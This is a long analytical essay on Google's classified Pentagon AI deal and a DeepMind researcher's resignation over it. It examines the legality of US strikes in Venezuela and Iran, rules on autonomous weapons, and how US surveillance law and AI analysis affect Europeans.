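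Lawyers inside the executive branch interpret that law. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, advises the president on whether he may order an operation, and other agencies treat its opinions as binding. Pentagon and military lawyers then advise on the plan and the targets. Many of these opinions stay secret, and the lawyers ultimately answer to the people whose plans they review. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. That gave their successors a reason to be careful about saying no, though it doesn't show that later legal advice was wrong.

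Courts rarely correct the executive's lawyers on the use of force. After US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2010 that judges could not decide whether the attack had been justified.

An operation can comply with US law and still violate international law, because the two cover different issues. US law determines who may order an attack. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Presidents of both parties have claimed that they may order limited attacks without a vote in Congress if the attacks serve an important national interest and fall short of a full war.

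The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. The United States ratified the Charter in 1945, and its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. But the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1989 that the president could override the Charter's ban on force as a matter of domestic law. Other countries don't accept that this excuses a breach, but a US official who relies on the opinion can call an operation lawful even if it violates the Charter.

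The laws of war govern how armed forces fight, and they bind both sides regardless of who started the war. Attackers must aim only at military targets, do what they reasonably can to verify them, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules have more force inside the US government than the Charter does. The Pentagon teaches them to its troops, and a federal statute makes serious violations a crime.

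Suppose the president orders an air strike on an ammunition depot in a country that has attacked no one. His lawyers advise that a single strike is too small to need a vote in Congress. The depot is a military target and no civilians live nearby, so the strike also respects the laws of war. The strike still violates the UN Charter. If officers planned it with Gemini, the government would say they had used the model for a lawful purpose.

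### The boats, Venezuela and Iran

The first boat strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people whom the US government accused of smuggling drugs from Venezuela. By late February 2026 the campaign had killed about 150 people. The Trump administration had designated the drug cartels as terrorist organisations. It told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with them and could therefore attack their members as enemy fighters.

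UN human rights experts called the strikes extrajudicial executions, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that they violated human rights law and had to stop. They object that drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. Outside an armed conflict, officials may kill a suspect only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life, and a coastguard can usually stop a boat and arrest its crew. The government's case depends almost entirely on being at war with the cartels, but it has published little evidence of the organised, sustained fighting that international law requires for an armed conflict.

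Part of the first strike looks unlawful even if there was a war. A second hit killed two survivors who were holding on to the wreckage. The administration defended that hit as an attack on the boat and its cargo. But the Pentagon's own law-of-war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed sites in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The US government described this as a law enforcement operation with military support. UN experts condemned it as a serious and deliberate violation of the UN Charter. The experts have the stronger argument, because an American arrest warrant gives the United States no right to bomb another country. The United States used similar reasoning to justify its 1989 invasion of Panama, which ended with the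 arrest of the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Most governments were not persuaded, and the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion.

The Justice Department's opinion on the Venezuelan operation, released in redacted form that month, illustrates Mayrhofer's point better than anything in his note. The opinion found that the president had the power to order the operation. It did not settle whether the operation complied with international law, because the answer would not change the president's powers under US law.

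The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while the US was still negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. The US administration called the attack self-defence against an imminent threat and defence of an ally. Supporters add that Iran and the armed groups it backs had been attacking Israel and US forces for years. UN experts and many international lawyers called the war an illegal act of aggression. Most of them accept that a state may use force to stop an attack that is about to happen, but not to prevent a danger that may arise later. The US government has not publicly shown that an Iranian attack was about to happen.

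UN experts are independent specialists whose statements are not binding, and no international court is known to have ruled on any of the three operations. The United States can also veto a Security Council resolution against itself. But the legal objections to all three operations are strong, especially for Venezuela. The Venezuela and Iran operations also support the claim that the US military now wages offensive war, which is the basis of Mayrhofer's pacifist argument.

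### What part did AI play?

The best-documented use of AI in these operations is the Maven system in Iran. Palantir supplies this targeting software, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that officers can find targets and assign weapons to them. It grew out of Project Maven, but nothing suggests that Google, which left that programme, helped build the system used in Iran.

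Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace indicates how much checking the military had to do in a day, but not how long anyone spent on a particular building, because many teams worked at the same time and had probably prepared some targets months earlier.

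One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials cited in press reports blamed old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much trust in AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

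Palantir may be right, because software that works as designed will still point to the wrong building if its data is out of date. An honest mistake about a target does not necessarily violate the laws of war. But the law required the officers to do what they reasonably could to verify the target, and if they ignored warnings, they probably did not.

The Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, though he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike. His statement describes the procedure but does not establish how much the human checked. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that the military also used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation to capture Maduro. Claude's role in that operation is not public.

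No public evidence connects Google's models with any of these strikes. Google signed the classified deal two months after the war on Iran began, and the Pentagon's earlier use of Gemini for unclassified work is not evidence that it was used for targeting. The strikes are therefore relevant to the case against Google mainly because they suggest what the Pentagon considers lawful.

### What must a person decide before a weapon fires?

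US policy does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written by the research staff of Congress, notes that many news reports get this wrong. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes weapons by what the human operator does:

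- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A guided missile fired at a particular ship is an example.
- An operator-supervised weapon can select its own targets, but a person watches it and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human help.

The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment applies to all of them. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment can consist of deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

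A commander might, for example, send an armed drone into an area of desert for an hour, set to destroy any tanks it finds. The drone picks the tanks, and nobody approves the individual shots. Under the directive, this could count as appropriate human judgment because the commander chose the place, the time and the kind of target. If the Pentagon reads "appropriate human oversight" in Google's contract the same way, the contract allows this use too.

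The directive requires testing and approval of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. A weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and must attack only within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from it, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles or drones to protect bases and ships from sudden attacks.

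These are real safeguards, and people who use the weapons must also follow the laws of war and applicable treaties. But a cautious official and an aggressive one could interpret the central phrase very differently. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

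For a model like Gemini, the directive's scope may matter more than the word "appropriate". It covers weapon systems and excludes other autonomous systems. A program on a server that reads intelligence reports and recommends buildings to bomb would probably fall outside it, even though its recommendations may determine who is killed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants to update the definitions but keep their basic structure.

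The rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and required him to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

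No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain it, but does not need their consent.

### Should suppliers set the limits?

Trump's memorandum also rejects the idea that AI companies should restrict the military. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, weaken or substantially alter, without the government's approval, an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum requires AI to comply with "applicable laws" and protects the constitutional rights of Americans, but it does not mention international law.

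The main argument for this policy is that governments, unlike Sundar Pichai, answer to voters. The memorandum traces the military's legitimacy to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. A company may also have worse motives than a government. For example, it could refuse to support a justified war because it wants to keep selling phones in the enemy's country.

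Another reason is that an army cannot rely on a supplier who may refuse on the day of an operation. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

This is a good reason to deny suppliers control over ongoing operations, but a weak reason to reject limits that both sides agree to in advance. If a contract bars the military from using a model to select targets, officers can plan for that and buy another model for the purpose. Governments also attach conditions to their help. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected smuggling boats with the United States because it considered US strikes on the boats illegal.

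The democratic argument depends on how well the democratic checks work. Congress authorised none of the three operations in advance. In January 2026 the Senate blocked a measure that would have required its approval for further military action in Venezuela, with Vice President JD Vance casting the deciding vote. A defender of the government can fairly reply that the democratic process worked, because elected senators had the chance to restrain the president and chose not to. But the people on the boats, in Caracas and in Minab had no vote in US elections. International law is supposed to protect them, but domestic checks enforce it less than any other part of the law.

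Google would be a poor substitute for a court, because it has no special competence to judge a strike and reportedly could not see one being planned. But it can decide what to sell without supervising a war. Google should leave command of military operations to the elected government, but that does not oblige it to offer its models for every use the government's lawyers approve, or prevent Mayrhofer from objecting to the sale.

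### What is Congress proposing?

People who want elected politicians to set the limits have reason to support legislation, and Congress has a serious proposal before it. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which contains rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

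- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.
- Systems must comply with international law, the laws of war and applicable treaties.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

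The draft would turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer weaken them unilaterally. Records of how a system chose its targets would also help investigators after a strike like the one on Minab. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The Pentagon has requested a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would check whether the systems work.

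Naming international law is a limited improvement on "any lawful purpose", because the requirement concerns how the military designs and operates its systems. It would not stop a president from starting a war in breach of the UN Charter and fighting it with weapons that meet every standard in the bill.

The proposal has support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Other Democrats wanted stricter limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching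 them, and several rival bills had more specific protections against domestic surveillance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" for AI weapons that would set a minimum time for human decisions, according to Axios. The group argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think is just approving whatever the machine suggests. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce than a standard such as "appropriate", but five seconds is too short to find out that a building on an old map is now a school.

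None of this was law by early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

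The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and an internal memo of 30 November set its start date as 1 October 2027. Under the memo, officials also had to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

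## Does the deal endanger European researchers and citizens?

US law lets the government spy on Europeans in Europe, and no known term of Google's contract prevents the Pentagon from using Gemini to do it. Mayrhofer's warning about surveillance is therefore well founded as to what the deal permits, but no public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini this way. Nothing known about the deal gives the Pentagon access to Google users' data.

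In his farewell note, Mayrhofer wrote that the US government had become hostile to him as a European academic, that lawful use would include mass surveillance of EU citizens, and that Google's AI would likely be used "directly against me and mine". Some news summaries reduced this to a danger for European researchers, leaving out most of the people he was worried about. Business Insider mentioned EU citizens but softened the claim, writing that lawful use "could" include mass surveillance of them. It also described the hostility as directed at educational institutions in general.

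### Has the US government become hostile to European academics?

Mayrhofer cited a Politico article about Ghent University in Belgium, which warned its staff in spring 2025 about the risks of working with the United States. According to Belga's *UGent warns of possible academic risks in cooperating with US under Trump*, the university warned travellers about stricter border controls and possible consequences for criticising the US government. It told researchers to be cautious if US officials questioned them about diversity or climate policy, and to consult the university before answering. Ghent also advised them to keep sensitive data only on its own servers, and it began to check new partnerships with US institutions against its human rights policy.

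Ghent's warning was milder than the headline of The Brussels Times' *Ghent University warns against collaborating with US under Trump* (2025) suggests, because the university did not tell anyone to stop working with Americans. Much of its concern was about pressure on universities inside the United States. At the time, the Trump administration was planning to freeze $2.3 billion in federal funding for Harvard. The warning is good evidence that a European university took the risks seriously, but it does not describe harm to any particular European researcher.

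Other European institutions reacted similarly. The rector of the University of Copenhagen advised staff on travelling to the United States, and University Post's *Heading to the US?* summed up his message as "Check your devices". ALLEA, the federation of European academies of sciences, issued a statement on American threats to academic freedom. More than 100 institutions and organisations signed it, according to the University of Groningen's *UG endorses European statement on American threats to academic freedom*.

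Some academics stayed away from the United States. Jan Danckaert, who heads the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels, pulled out of a Belgian trade mission to California in October 2025. He no longer expected to qualify for a visa because he had criticised the US government's treatment of universities, according to The Brussels Times' *VUB chancellor pulls out of US trade mission citing visa worries* (2025), which does not say that he had applied for one. Ghent University's rector, Petra De Sutter, also declined to go, although most Belgian universities planned to take part.

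In March 2025, US officials refused entry to a French space scientist on his way to a conference near Houston. France's research minister said the officials had found messages on his phone criticising Trump's science policy. The US Department of Homeland Security called the claim of a political motive "blatantly false" and said he was carrying confidential information from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which government was right.

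US border officials rarely search phones. In the year to September 2024, Customs and Border Protection reported 47,047 searches of electronic devices among about 420 million arrivals, or roughly one for every 9,000. Its 14,899 searches from April to June 2025 were a quarterly record at the time, but still affected only a tiny share of travellers. The totals include searches of Americans, and do not show how many searches involved academics or why officials made them.

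US visa policy is better evidence for Mayrhofer's argument. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas, which many visiting researchers use, to make their social media profiles public. It told consular officers to look for signs of hostility towards the United States, including its government. In December the department barred five Europeans from the country, among them the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The US government says such measures protect national security and free speech, but they make entry depend partly on a foreigner's opinions or political work.

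The effect on research is hard to measure. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof. David Rabban on the challenges for academic freedom* (2026), Rabban, an American legal scholar, said foreign professors had become less likely to travel to the United States. He thought American professors were also travelling abroad less.

Mayrhofer's claim is partly right. The US government has put heavy pressure on its own universities and now screens some foreign visitors for their opinions, so a European academic who criticises that government has reason to worry about getting a visa. But there is little evidence of a policy against European academics as a group, and Mayrhofer did not report that officials had refused him entry or searched his phone. The agencies that control visas and borders aren't part of the Pentagon, so he needs his second claim, about surveillance, to connect their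 hostility with Google's deal.

### Why does a limit on "domestic" surveillance leave Europeans out?

Google's contract discourages only "domestic mass surveillance". An Austrian in Linz has to rely on US law for protection from the Pentagon's other surveillance, and that law treats foreigners abroad much less favourably than Americans:

1. **The constitution:** The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect a Mexican citizen whose homes in Mexico American agents had searched without a warrant.
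2. **The surveillance statute:** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) distinguishes between US persons and everyone else. A fact sheet by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) defines a US person as an American citizen, a legal permanent resident or a company. To spy on one inside the United States, an agency normally needs a court order for that person. Section 702 of the act allowed agencies to target other people abroad without individual orders.
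3. **The president's rules:** Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most spying that takes place outside the United States. An agency that copies messages from a cable in another country under this order needs no court's approval to target a foreigner.

Surveillance of Europeans in Europe can therefore be legal under US law without being "domestic". Such surveillance meets the contract's requirement of lawfulness, and the contract's wording against domestic surveillance does not apply to it.

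Location matters as well as nationality. Section 702 did not allow agencies to target anyone inside the United States, so Mayrhofer was protected from such targeting while he lived in California but lost that protection when he moved back to Austria.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Department of Defense. The deal covers the department's classified networks, so it could give the NSA access to Gemini. It is not publicly known whether the NSA uses Gemini this way.

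The limits OpenAI and Anthropic set on surveillance do not protect Europeans either, whereas Google's 2018 rule, which it has since abandoned, applied regardless of where people lived.

One argument for the distinction is that a government has more power over people in its own country, whom it can arrest, tax or prosecute, so they need more protection from it. Europeans also benefit from some American spying. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which limits such spying, says that this spying helps protect the citizens of allies as well as Americans. In August 2024, for example, a CIA warning helped Austrian police stop a planned attack on Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna.

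This can justify spying on a suspected terrorist in Vienna, but it does not justify having no limit on mass surveillance of everyone else there. A state can also extend privacy protections beyond its borders. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, but still allowed the service to spy on them under stricter rules.

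### Is Section 702 still in force?

Section 702 has expired without a replacement, but the surveillance continues. Congress renewed the law for two years in April 2024 and later extended it to 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that many Democrats had withdrawn their support after Trump briefly put Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, in charge of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

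Collection can continue because existing approvals remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Once a year, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve its rules for choosing targets and handling their data. The agencies then pick the targets themselves and order communications companies to help. The court reportedly gave its last approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.

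US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The number includes targets worldwide, and the share who are EU citizens is not public.

Defenders of the law say that numbers like these show it is not mass surveillance. Even 350,000 people are only about one in 23,000 worldwide. The House Democrats' fact sheet describes the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers.

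But the law lets an agency target a foreigner who poses no danger, as long as it expects to obtain foreign intelligence. That can include information about another government that bears on US foreign policy. A European official's emails about trade talks could qualify, and so could those of a professor who advises the official. Since 2024 the definition of foreign intelligence has also covered the international drug trade.

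The agencies also collect the messages of people who write to a target. The number of these people is unknown, but if each target had 100 contacts, the agencies would collect messages from about 35 million people, or fewer if targets shared contacts. Section 702 is best described as targeted surveillance that also reaches a very large number of other people.

Executive Order 12333 comes closer to what most people mean by mass surveillance. It allows bulk collection, in which an agency copies a large amount of traffic without first choosing whose messages it wants. Mayrhofer therefore describes US law correctly when he says that lawful use includes mass surveillance of EU citizens, though a later order limits this surveillance.

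Congress is not planning to change this for Europeans. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January, Sledge reports, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics insist on reforms. The most important proposed reform would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for an American. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that officials still wouldn't need one to search for a European. As of 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill.

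The official statistics also focus on Americans. The FBI counts its searches for Americans, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but ODNI publishes no such count for Europeans.

If Congress does nothing, Europeans who use American services will gain some protection in March. The government would generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent, and a professor who merely knows something useful is neither. But spying abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue, and two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an order to fill the gap "if necessary".

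### What protects Europeans from American spying?

Executive Order 14086 is the main American safeguard for Europeans. President Joe Biden signed it in October 2022, after the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. It applies to signals intelligence, such as intercepted calls and messages, whether US agencies collect it under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333.

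The order names twelve legitimate aims, such as understanding foreign governments and preventing terrorism, and requires spying to be proportionate to its aim. Agencies may collect in bulk only if they cannot reasonably get the information by targeting, and only against six kinds of threat, including terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The order also prohibits spying meant to suppress criticism or dissent. This protects foreigners too, so the NSA would break American rules if it read a Belgian rector's emails to silence him.

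These limits apply whether or not an analyst uses Gemini to read the messages. They are part of what "lawful" means in Google's contract, but Mayrhofer's note does not mention them. His argument would have been stronger if he had explained why he did not trust them.

There are good reasons not to rely on the limits in Executive Order 14086. The president can add to the aims it allows, and he can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. He can also revoke the order without asking Congress. The order covers only signals intelligence, so it probably does not limit what analysts do with public posts or with data that the government buys from brokers.

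A European who suspects illegal spying can complain to their national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to an official in Washington. A dissatisfied complainant can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court. The court can order an agency to delete data, but it never tells complainants whether anyone spied on them. It tells them only that the review either found no violation or led to an order for a remedy.

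Despite its name, the court is part of the US Justice Department. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the Vienna campaign group noyb, argues that the court is independent only because Biden's order made it so, and that Trump can change the order at any moment. noyb's founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended the two earlier agreements.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is supposed to check whether the agencies follow the order. It should have five members and needs three to conduct official business. According to the campaign group EPIC (2025), the White House dismissed three members in January 2025, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, leaving only the Republican Beth Williams. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page still listed no other member in November 2026.

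The board still publishes staff reports, including one in April 2026 that praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board replied that it was following rules its full membership had adopted in 2024. The report may still be accurate, since the staff can examine secret files, but a single member cannot provide the mix of political views the board's founders intended.

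There is evidence that agencies sometimes break their rules. The FBI has admitted that it improperly searched Section 702 data for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. Those searches were for Americans, whom the law protects best. Mistakes about Europeans would probably be harder to discover, because fewer people are looking for them.

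### Do European courts accept these safeguards?

For now, the EU accepts American protections for personal data. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that Executive Order 14086 and other American rules were adequate, so it approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework lets companies in Europe send personal data to American firms that promise to follow its privacy rules. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026.

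Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* that the General Court upheld the decision in September 2025. The court judged the American system as it stood in July 2023, so the ruling does not show that the safeguards survived the dismissals of 2025. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

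A newer dispute began on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The agency enforces American companies' promises under the framework, and the EU's decision approving the framework refers to the agency 259 times by noyb's count. noyb concluded that the framework had collapsed and asked the European Commission to withdraw its approval. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, asked for a review.

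EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said in November that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial part of the framework, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. She has a point, because the Federal Trade Commission polices companies, not the NSA. But the ruling makes it harder to believe that other American watchdogs can resist the president, and Schrems's lawyers are preparing a new case.

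European courts can do little about the risk that Mayrhofer described. If the Court of Justice struck down the framework, companies would need another legal basis for sending data to the United States, and some might keep more of it in Europe. But the court could not order the NSA to stop intercepting messages or analysing them with Gemini. A ruling against the framework might even remove one of Washington's reasons for keeping Executive Order 14086.

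### Does the deal give the Pentagon Google users' data?

As far as is known, the deal does not give the Pentagon access to Gmail accounts, search histories or Android phones. Google supplies an AI model, which analyses the material its user provides. An analyst with Gemini on a classified network can ask it to summarise 500 intercepted emails, but cannot use it to open a stranger's inbox.

Other laws can force Google to hand over data. Under Section 702, the government sends an American company an order that names, for example, an email address, and the company must produce the messages. The company can challenge the order before the surveillance court, which can punish it for contempt if it refuses to obey. In criminal cases, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it in Europe.

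Google had these duties long before it signed the classified deal. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 listed it among the companies that supplied data under Section 702. Google denied giving the government direct access to its servers and said it handed over data only as the law required. Mayrhofer joined Google four years later, so his complaint makes sense only if AI analysis adds to a risk he already knew about.

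Encryption protects against both dangers. If only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, Google cannot hand over its contents, and Gemini cannot read an encrypted copy that the NSA has taken from a cable. When a US grand jury demanded data from the messaging app Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the dates on which an account was created and last connected. Other services keep more records of who contacted whom and when, and an AI model can analyse those. Providers can also read ordinary emails and many cloud backups.

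Europeans worried about the deal gain more from using encrypted services than from giving up the Gemini chatbot, because giving it up would not affect the Pentagon's use of the model.

### What would AI add?

AI lets an agency quickly read messages that it already has but would otherwise never have time to look at. Suppose the NSA has copied 20,000 unencrypted messages from a cable outside the United States. They belong to Eva, an Austrian chemist who is not suspected of anything but sometimes writes to a colleague in Tehran.

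An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each message needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to read them all, which costs more than $8,000 at $50 an hour. The agency would not spend that much on Eva, so the analyst searches for a few names and keywords and reads perhaps a hundred results, and the rest of her messages stay private in practice.

A model can read all five years of Eva's correspondence without a translator for her German. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. If her 20,000 messages average 200 tokens each, they total 4 million tokens, which would cost $4 to process at an assumed price of $1 per million.

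The difference matters most for large groups. Reading the messages of 100,000 researchers like Eva would take 8,000 analysts a year, but the model could do it for $400,000. Computing on a classified network probably costs more, but the agency could afford even ten times that price. These numbers are assumptions and don't describe what the NSA does, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact size.

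An analyst could also use the model to answer questions for which no keyword exists, such as which of the researchers seem to need money or which have quarrelled with their employers. The answers might help a spy agency recruit informants.

The model would make mistakes, and it would make more of them in a larger group. Suppose ten of the 100,000 researchers are passing secrets to Iran, and the model finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 1,000 people. Only about one in a hundred people on its list would be guilty. A busy analyst might pass the list on without checking each case.

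Section 702 allowed officials to search the data collected under it when they vetted foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. A false suspicion could lead them to deny Eva a visa, and she might never learn why. Information from the Pentagon's surveillance could therefore reach the agencies whose treatment of academics worried Mayrhofer.

Executive Order 14086 would let an analyst run such a search to find people who help Iran's nuclear programme, but not to find and silence researchers who have criticised the president. Both searches take a few seconds, and Google reportedly could not see either.

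Some evidence suggests the government wants to combine AI with this kind of data. EPIC (2026) says officials want to use AI on information from data brokers and Section 702. EPIC is campaigning against Section 702, and its claim does not mention Gemini. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of Hamas. That project targeted foreigners' opinions, but the Pentagon did not run it.

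Google's contribution is smaller than the example may suggest. The NSA has used computers to search and translate messages for decades, and the Pentagon can get comparable models from other companies. AI in general makes it practical for the agency to read more messages. Google's deal adds one more good model, with no known rule against using it on people like Eva.

### "Directly against me and mine"

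Mayrhofer's prediction that Google's AI would be used against him personally has the least support. No public evidence suggests that the Pentagon has analysed his messages with Gemini, or that it is interested in him.

Mayrhofer's field makes the worry more reasonable for him than for most professors. In 2014 the German broadcasters NDR and WDR published rules from an NSA search program that singled out servers belonging to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Sebastian Hahn, a computer science student in Erlangen, ran one of those servers. Criminals and spies also use such tools, so an intelligence agency can have a legitimate interest in them, but Hahn was a European volunteer working on privacy. Mayrhofer also works on network privacy, and many of his contacts probably do too.

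How likely the prediction is depends on what he meant by "against". If Gemini summarises a thousand intercepted emails and one of them mentions him, he has lost some privacy but may suffer no other harm. This could easily happen to a well-connected security researcher if the NSA uses the model on intercepted messages. An official is much less likely to use Gemini to decide whether to recruit him, refuse him a visa or damage his career. The word "directly" suggests he meant this more serious harm, but he gave no evidence for it.

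Mayrhofer could hardly have obtained evidence that he was a target, since the targets are secret and the review court would not tell him whether he was one. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think he is safe. "Mine" is easier to defend if it means Europeans in general, because American agencies have hundreds of thousands of targets around the world and almost certainly collect the messages of some innocent people in the EU. It is not known whether Gemini is used to read those messages.

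## What did his resignation and the later ones achieve?

No public evidence shows that the resignations changed the classified deal. They helped loosen a clause that barred some DeepMind researchers for life from criticising the company. They also gave outsiders a rare view of how Google treated objections from its staff.

### Who left, and why?

Mayrhofer gave notice on 18 May because he would not work, even indirectly, for a military that wages offensive war. Alex Turner left on 9 June, while Mayrhofer was still serving out his notice. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Turner had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team. Turner explained in July that once Google had signed the deal, he "just couldn't do any more work". He had not joined another AI company and was unemployed. He thought he would have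 stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed, and he knew of no one else except Mayrhofer who had left over the deal.

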